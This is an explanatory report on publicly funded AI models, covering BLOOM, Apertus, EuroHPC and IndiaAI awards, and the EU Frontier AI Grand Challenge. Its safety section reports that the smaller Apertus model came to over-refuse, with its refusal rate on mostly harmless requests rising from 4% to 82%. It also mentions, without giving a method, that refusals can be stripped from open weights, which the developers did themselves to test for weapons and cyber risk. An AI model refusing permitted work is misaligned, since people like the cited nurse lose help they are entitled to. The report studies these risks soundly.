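The best-known early model from a public machine is BLOOM, which an international group of volunteers trained on Jean Zay in 2022. It had 176 billion weights, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and covered 46 human languages. According to *BLOOM* (2022), training ran on 384 GPUs for about three and a half months and took 1,082,990 hours of computing. The team released the weights under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses.

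BLOOM was trained on about 366 billion tokens, only two for each weight. Developers soon found that much smaller models trained on far more text performed better and cost less to run. BLOOM was therefore a practical tool only briefly, though many academics learned from it how to train a large model.

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained Apertus on Alps, the Swiss national machine, and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The larger version has fewer than half as many weights as BLOOM but used about 17 times as much training compute. They published the data and training code as well as the weights. In October 2026, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues) described an update that can also understand images and speech.

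The updated Apertus is good for a fully open model, and its smaller version follows instructions better than any other model in the comparison. But it is well behind the best models whose makers release only the weights. On a test of finding information in texts of about 128,000 tokens, the larger Apertus scored 66%, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, with well under half as many weights, scored 95%. On short factual questions, both versions of Apertus gave false answers about six or seven times in ten.

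A fairer test of a national-language model is whether it serves people whom commercial developers neglect. When transcribing Ukrainian speech, the larger Apertus model got 31% of words wrong, compared with 58% for Qwen2.5-Omni, the best of the three rival audio models. In Polish, the smaller Apertus model got 44% wrong, compared with 65% for the best rival. The rivals were far better in English. Apertus has therefore narrowed the gap between languages, but the smaller model's Polish transcripts still contain too many errors to be useful.

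| Model | Public machine | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | What the developers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | About 4 × 10²³ | Weights and code, with limits on use |
| Lucie | Jean Zay, France | 7 billion | About 10²³ | An open-source model |
| TildeOpen, 2025 | LUMI, Finland | 30 billion | About 4 × 10²³ | Weights |
| Apertus, 2025 | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Weights, data and code |

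The figures for BLOOM, Lucie and TildeOpen are estimates from the rule of thumb.

Many other European projects are smaller or aim at one language. LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland, has supported *MiniLingua* (2025), a model with about a billion weights for European languages, and *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025), which produced models that sort and search text rather than write it. Among the larger projects, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 more. OpenEuroLLM, a partnership of companies and research institutions, has used machines in several countries to train a 9-billion-weight model called Prelude and work on a 32-billion-weight one.

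Some models trained on public machines did not need mission steering to get computing time. The German project OpenGPT-X trained its models partly on the JUWELS machine in Jülich, and won the time through peer review and a competitive selection, according to *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (2025). Evidently, a European language model can win time from a panel that compares proposals from every field.

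These projects document their models' test scores much better than their use. To judge whether a national model justified its computing time, a funder needs to know which schools, companies or ministries still use it a year later.

### Scientific models

Scientific models are often much smaller, and their size is a poor guide to their value. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which governments fund jointly, has used an AI model in its daily forecasts since February 2025. Training it took about a week on 64 GPUs, which is less than 11,000 GPU-hours, or roughly one AIRR entry award.

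In 2025 Argonne ran a much larger weather model, AERIS, on 10,080 of Aurora's nodes. AERIS has up to 80 billion weights, and it beat ECMWF's conventional forecasts in its developers' tests. The smaller model still had a much easier route to users, because the centre that built it also issues the forecasts.

Argonne has also worked on language models for science. In 2023 Intel announced plans to train a model with up to a trillion weights on Aurora. The laboratory's AuroraGPT project began with models of about 7 billion weights, so the announcement is weak evidence of what the machine produced. In biology, an Argonne-led team trained models of up to 25 billion weights on gene sequences in 2022 and used them to identify new variants of the COVID-19 virus.

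The Genesis Mission is funding a wide range of scientific models. DOE lists Fusion-FM, a general model for magnetic fusion, and GRID-UNI, which would help run the power grid. Other teams are working on quantum magnets and automated biology laboratories. DOE also wants surrogate models, which imitate a slow simulation closely enough to replace it in most uses. A good surrogate can be small, since its purpose is to be fast.

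The mission's shared models are more ambitious. A group called the Transformational AI Models Consortium is to build "self-improving AI models" from DOE's data, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*. The December 2025 announcement, which also covered 37 other awards for basic AI work, did not give the planned models' size or training compute, so outsiders cannot yet compare them with Apertus or commercial models.

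### Companies that governments choose

India has offered individual companies far more computing power than Britain has. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024, pays private data centres for GPUs and subsidises their use. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national language model and promised it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. Running continuously, those chips would supply 17.9 million GPU-hours, nearly 13 times the largest AIRR award. At 40% of peak speed, that is about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

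The mission selected three more companies that May. Soket AI planned an open model with 120 billion weights, Gnani AI a model for speech, and Gan AI one that turns text into speech. By autumn the mission had chosen 12 organisations in all. BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, had the most ambitious plan, with up to a trillion weights.

Sarvam had proposed a model with 70 billion weights, but in February 2026 it presented two, with 30 billion and 105 billion. Both are "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token and so take much less computing to train than ordinary models of the same size. The company probably either used only part of the computing that 4,096 chips could provide in six months or used much of it for experiments. India's approach let one start-up change its plans, which a smaller award would not have allowed.

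Cosine will use its award from Britain's Sovereign AI Unit for a coding model "built, owned and deployed entirely in the UK", as Tarre reported. Cosine's software handles more than 38 programming languages, including old ones such as Fortran and COBOL, which some defence and nuclear systems still use and mainstream coding tools may handle poorly.

With the award, Cosine could train a model with 8 billion weights from scratch. That would be small for a coding model by 2026 standards, so Cosine would probably get a better product by adapting a much larger open model. But most of the best open models are Chinese. If Cosine started from one of them, Britain would own the finished product without being able to make the most expensive part of it.

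### How award rules shape the models

People who design allocation programmes often assume that their rules affect which models get built. Four versions of this assumption are common, and some are better supported than others.

Lack of time is rarely the real reason that teams with only a few months fine-tune a model instead of training one from scratch. BLOOM, Lucie and Apertus each took about three months to train, and EuroHPC has made three-month awards for training large models from scratch. It gave 800,000 node-hours on LUMI for a model with 32 billion weights, according to EuroHPC JU's *Joint Proof of Concept*, and 600,000 on Leonardo in Italy for one with 27 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models*. Those are plans rather than results, but they show that a funder can fit a big training run into a short award.

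The small size of awards explains fine-tuning better than their short length does. A team with 10,000 GPU-hours can do little else with a large model, however many months it has. Even the largest AIRR award could not have trained the bigger Apertus model, but it might have covered the main training for the 2026 update. Xu and colleagues trained the 70-billion-weight model on about 2 trillion more tokens and the 8-billion one on about 4 trillion more. By the rule of thumb, this took about 10²⁴ FLOP for both models together. Length still matters for teams that must prepare their data and software during the award, since an early fault can use up most of a three-month allocation.

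A duty to publish does not necessarily lead to open weights, because a scientist can publish a paper about a model without releasing the model. Winners of the EU's earlier Large AI Grand Challenge had to either release their model under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their findings, so a winner could comply with only a paper. Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC’s Large AI Grand Challenge* names the companies that won in June 2024. Tilde, a Latvian language technology firm, went further than the rules required and released its model, TildeOpen, for commercial use as well.

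The awards of computing time for BLOOM and Apertus attracted developers who already wanted to build open models. A rule that explicitly covers model weights is more likely to change what a company does.

Themed calls produce specialised models, though again mostly through selection. EuroHPC JU's *Big data, bigger compute, smarter radiology* describes Radium, a medical-imaging start-up that gained access to Leonardo through a call for AI in science and used it to build its models. Radium would have built medical-imaging models under any call, so the theme mainly helped to decide which applicant got the computing hours. A theme can also change the research when an applicant would rather work on something else, as with the hypothetical safety team that might have switched to a protein model to please AIRR's reviewers.

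The last assumption is that rules like INCITE's, which favour projects that use a large part of the machine at once, encourage very large single runs. AERIS fits this assumption well, since a weather model does not need 10,000 nodes to be useful. Apertus does not fit it, because its team used a large run to finish a 70-billion-weight model by a certain date. Training used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 main chips in Alps (38%) and would have taken about a year on a quarter as many.

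A run of that size affects everyone else on the machine. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, describe how CSCS temporarily gave the project more nodes to meet release deadlines. Preparing the training text put so much load on shared storage that other users had trouble reaching their files. When the team checked which websites refused to have their text used for training, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, unrelated scientific projects would have lost outside services they needed.

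### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The European Union has gone further than any of these rules by specifying the model it wants. In February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, with one winner and a two-month deadline. The main conditions appear in CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026):

- The model must have at least 400 billion weights and a modular design, such as a mixture of experts.
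- It must comply with the EU's AI Act, and its weights and architecture must be open.
- A private company that is established in the EU and under EU control must lead the project.
- Applicants must already have developed models with more than 100 billion weights and have expertise in all official EU languages.
- The winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing resources for a year.

The organisers had used a similar method on a smaller scale in an earlier challenge. A winner on LUMI could get €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours, according to AI4Europe's *Large AI Grand Challenge*. Winners had 12 months to build a model with at least 30 billion weights, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. TildeOpen has just over 30 billion, so the rule seems to have directly affected its size.

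A minimum number of weights is a poor way to specify a good model. BLOOM would have met a 100-billion-weight minimum in 2022, but models a fraction of its size soon outperformed it. The total is even less informative for a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Training an ordinary 400-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a mixture of experts with the same total that used only 20 billion weights per token would take a twentieth of that. At the launch, the European Commission used looser wording, asking for computational capacity "equivalent to" at least 400 billion parameters (another word for weights).

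The organisers also wanted the model to outperform the best existing systems on a range of relevant tasks, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). That is the better goal, because users care about what a model can do. A more specific target, such as the best score on medical questions in Latvian or Maltese, would have been easier to check than "state of the art" and would have let applicants choose the cheapest way to reach it.

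On 19 June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, 2026). Domyn had the required experience. Its earlier models include one with 263 billion weights and one with 355 billion, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. The experience requirement protected the EU from a winner that had never trained a large model, but few European companies could meet it, and it excluded almost every newcomer.

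The prize provides an estimated 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat more than Apertus used and a tenth of Anthropic's figure. JUPITER in Jülich, EuroHPC's most powerful machine, has about 24,000 chips of the kind used in Isambard-AI, and 2.5% of its computing time for a year is about 5.3 million GPU-hours. EuroHPC's other machines might add half as much again. The estimate assumes that the chips run at 40% of peak speed. An ordinary model of the planned size would need about four times the estimated total, which explains why the organisers wanted a modular design.

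EUROPA will have about 500 billion weights and should be ready in 2027, according to *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). Domyn has already released Domyn Edge, a model with 4 billion weights, which it trained on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens. That took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of thumb, roughly 3% of the estimated prize. This is useful evidence that Domyn can work on a EuroHPC machine, but a model more than 100 times as large is much harder to engineer.

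Domyn may not need the public award. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*, reports that the company is building its own supercomputer in southern Italy with close to 6,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Those could supply about 50 million GPU-hours a year, several times the estimated award. If EUROPA succeeds, the Commission will find it hard to tell how much public compute contributed. The open-weights condition may be the more valuable part of the deal, because a company with that much debt would otherwise have good reason to keep its best model private.

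### What openness does for safety and misuse

Open models let outsiders do research that a company's API does not allow. Apertus comes with copies saved during training, so researchers can find out when an unwanted behaviour appeared. In one project, researchers tried to detect false answers from a model's internal activity. Their method worked on Meta's Llama but at first failed on Apertus, because the signals inside Apertus grew about a hundredfold towards its later layers. The method worked well once they corrected for this, and the Apertus team then used the finding in planning the next round of training.

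The same openness makes safeguards easy to remove. Anyone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developers cannot take the weights back. Xu and colleagues therefore removed the refusals from versions of their own models and tested how useful these were for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for attacking computers and for other serious crimes. They also gave outside testers access. A single danger that was both severe and likely would have been enough to stop the release.

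Apertus's developers acknowledge that the main protection against malicious use is the models' limited ability. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the larger Apertus model answered 57% of questions correctly, the same as Meta's Llama 3.3, which people could already download. Apertus therefore gives criminals little that they could not get before. This defence will weaken as public models improve, and it would not have protected anyone if Apertus had been the first model to reach that level.

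Safety training also made the smaller model refuse many more requests that look dangerous but are mostly harmless. Its refusal rate on a set of such requests rose from 4% to 82% during the later stages of training. A nurse who asks about drug overdoses may find such a model useless, and a determined attacker can still remove the refusals.

The problem is harder with biology and cyber models, because the dangerous ability may be the same as the useful one. A model that predicts which mutations help a virus spread could help vaccine designers or someone who wants to make a worse virus. A coding model that finds flaws in old Fortran programs helps their owners fix them and attackers break in. Developers can leave the riskiest data out of training, which is harder to undo than training the model to refuse, but this would defeat the purpose of a model built to study dangerous viruses. For such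 a model, limiting access to approved researchers seems safer than releasing the weights openly, though fewer people could then check it.

Closed models also have risks. If Cosine's model makes subtle mistakes in defence software, hardly anyone outside the company and its customers will be able to notice.

The dangers will also grow even if awards don't get larger, because better training methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. If efficiency tripled every year, then two years from now an award of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model that takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. In the discussion under backslashN's post, some readers feared that such gains would soon undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring large computers. Others replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, which nobody knows precisely.

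### Who checks for dangerous capabilities

The clearest legal check on public models in Europe is the EU AI Act's rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, described in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, even if they release the weights openly. Apertus is below the threshold, at about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP including its 2026 update. EUROPA could fall above or below it, depending on how efficiently Domyn uses its award and how much of its own computing it adds.

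Domyn's attitude to such checks matters more than usual because the company will decide how to test the model. Its chief executive, Uljan Sharka, has accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). Even if he is right about a competitor's marketing, he could still be too relaxed about a 500-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. The Commission would be wise to ask for outside tests before the release.

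A project on AIRR would need about 7 million GPU-hours at 40% of peak speed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which is nearly the whole budget of the 2026 open access call. No single award in that call could be nearly that large, so if Britain adopted the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, it would cover none of these projects. Anthropic has suggested the same threshold for American rules, but those rules would apply to large developers, whose models are general and very capable.

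Most allocation programmes rely on more general checks when they choose projects:

- **AIRR:** Reviewers consider ethics, and officials can look for security problems. None of the four criteria asks what the finished model could do in the wrong hands or how the team will release it.
- **INCITE:** The ban on personal data protects privacy but does not address misuse of a model.
- **Genesis Mission:** In March 2026 a group of experts from across DOE was still devising a plan for cybersecurity and for vetting users. The models consortium has a team for safety and security alongside one for AI self-improvement.
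- **Frontier AI Grand Challenge:** The winner must comply with the AI Act, so its duties depend partly on training compute.
- **Apertus:** The developers ran their own tests, with power to block a release. People who download the models must first accept rules on their use.

Vetting users and testing models address different dangers. Vetting can keep a hostile government's scientist off the Frontier supercomputer, but an honest biologist can pass every check and then publish a model that someone else misuses.

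A compute threshold is a reasonable way to find powerful general models but not dangerous specialised ones, which may need little compute. ECMWF's forecasting model needed less than 11,000 GPU-hours, and a worrying biology model might not need many more. On its application form, UKRI could ask any team training a model on pathogens, toxins or software attacks how it will test the model before release and who will be able to download it. Most applicants could skip these questions, and officials could send the few difficult cases to AISI, which already has the staff and secure computers to examine them.
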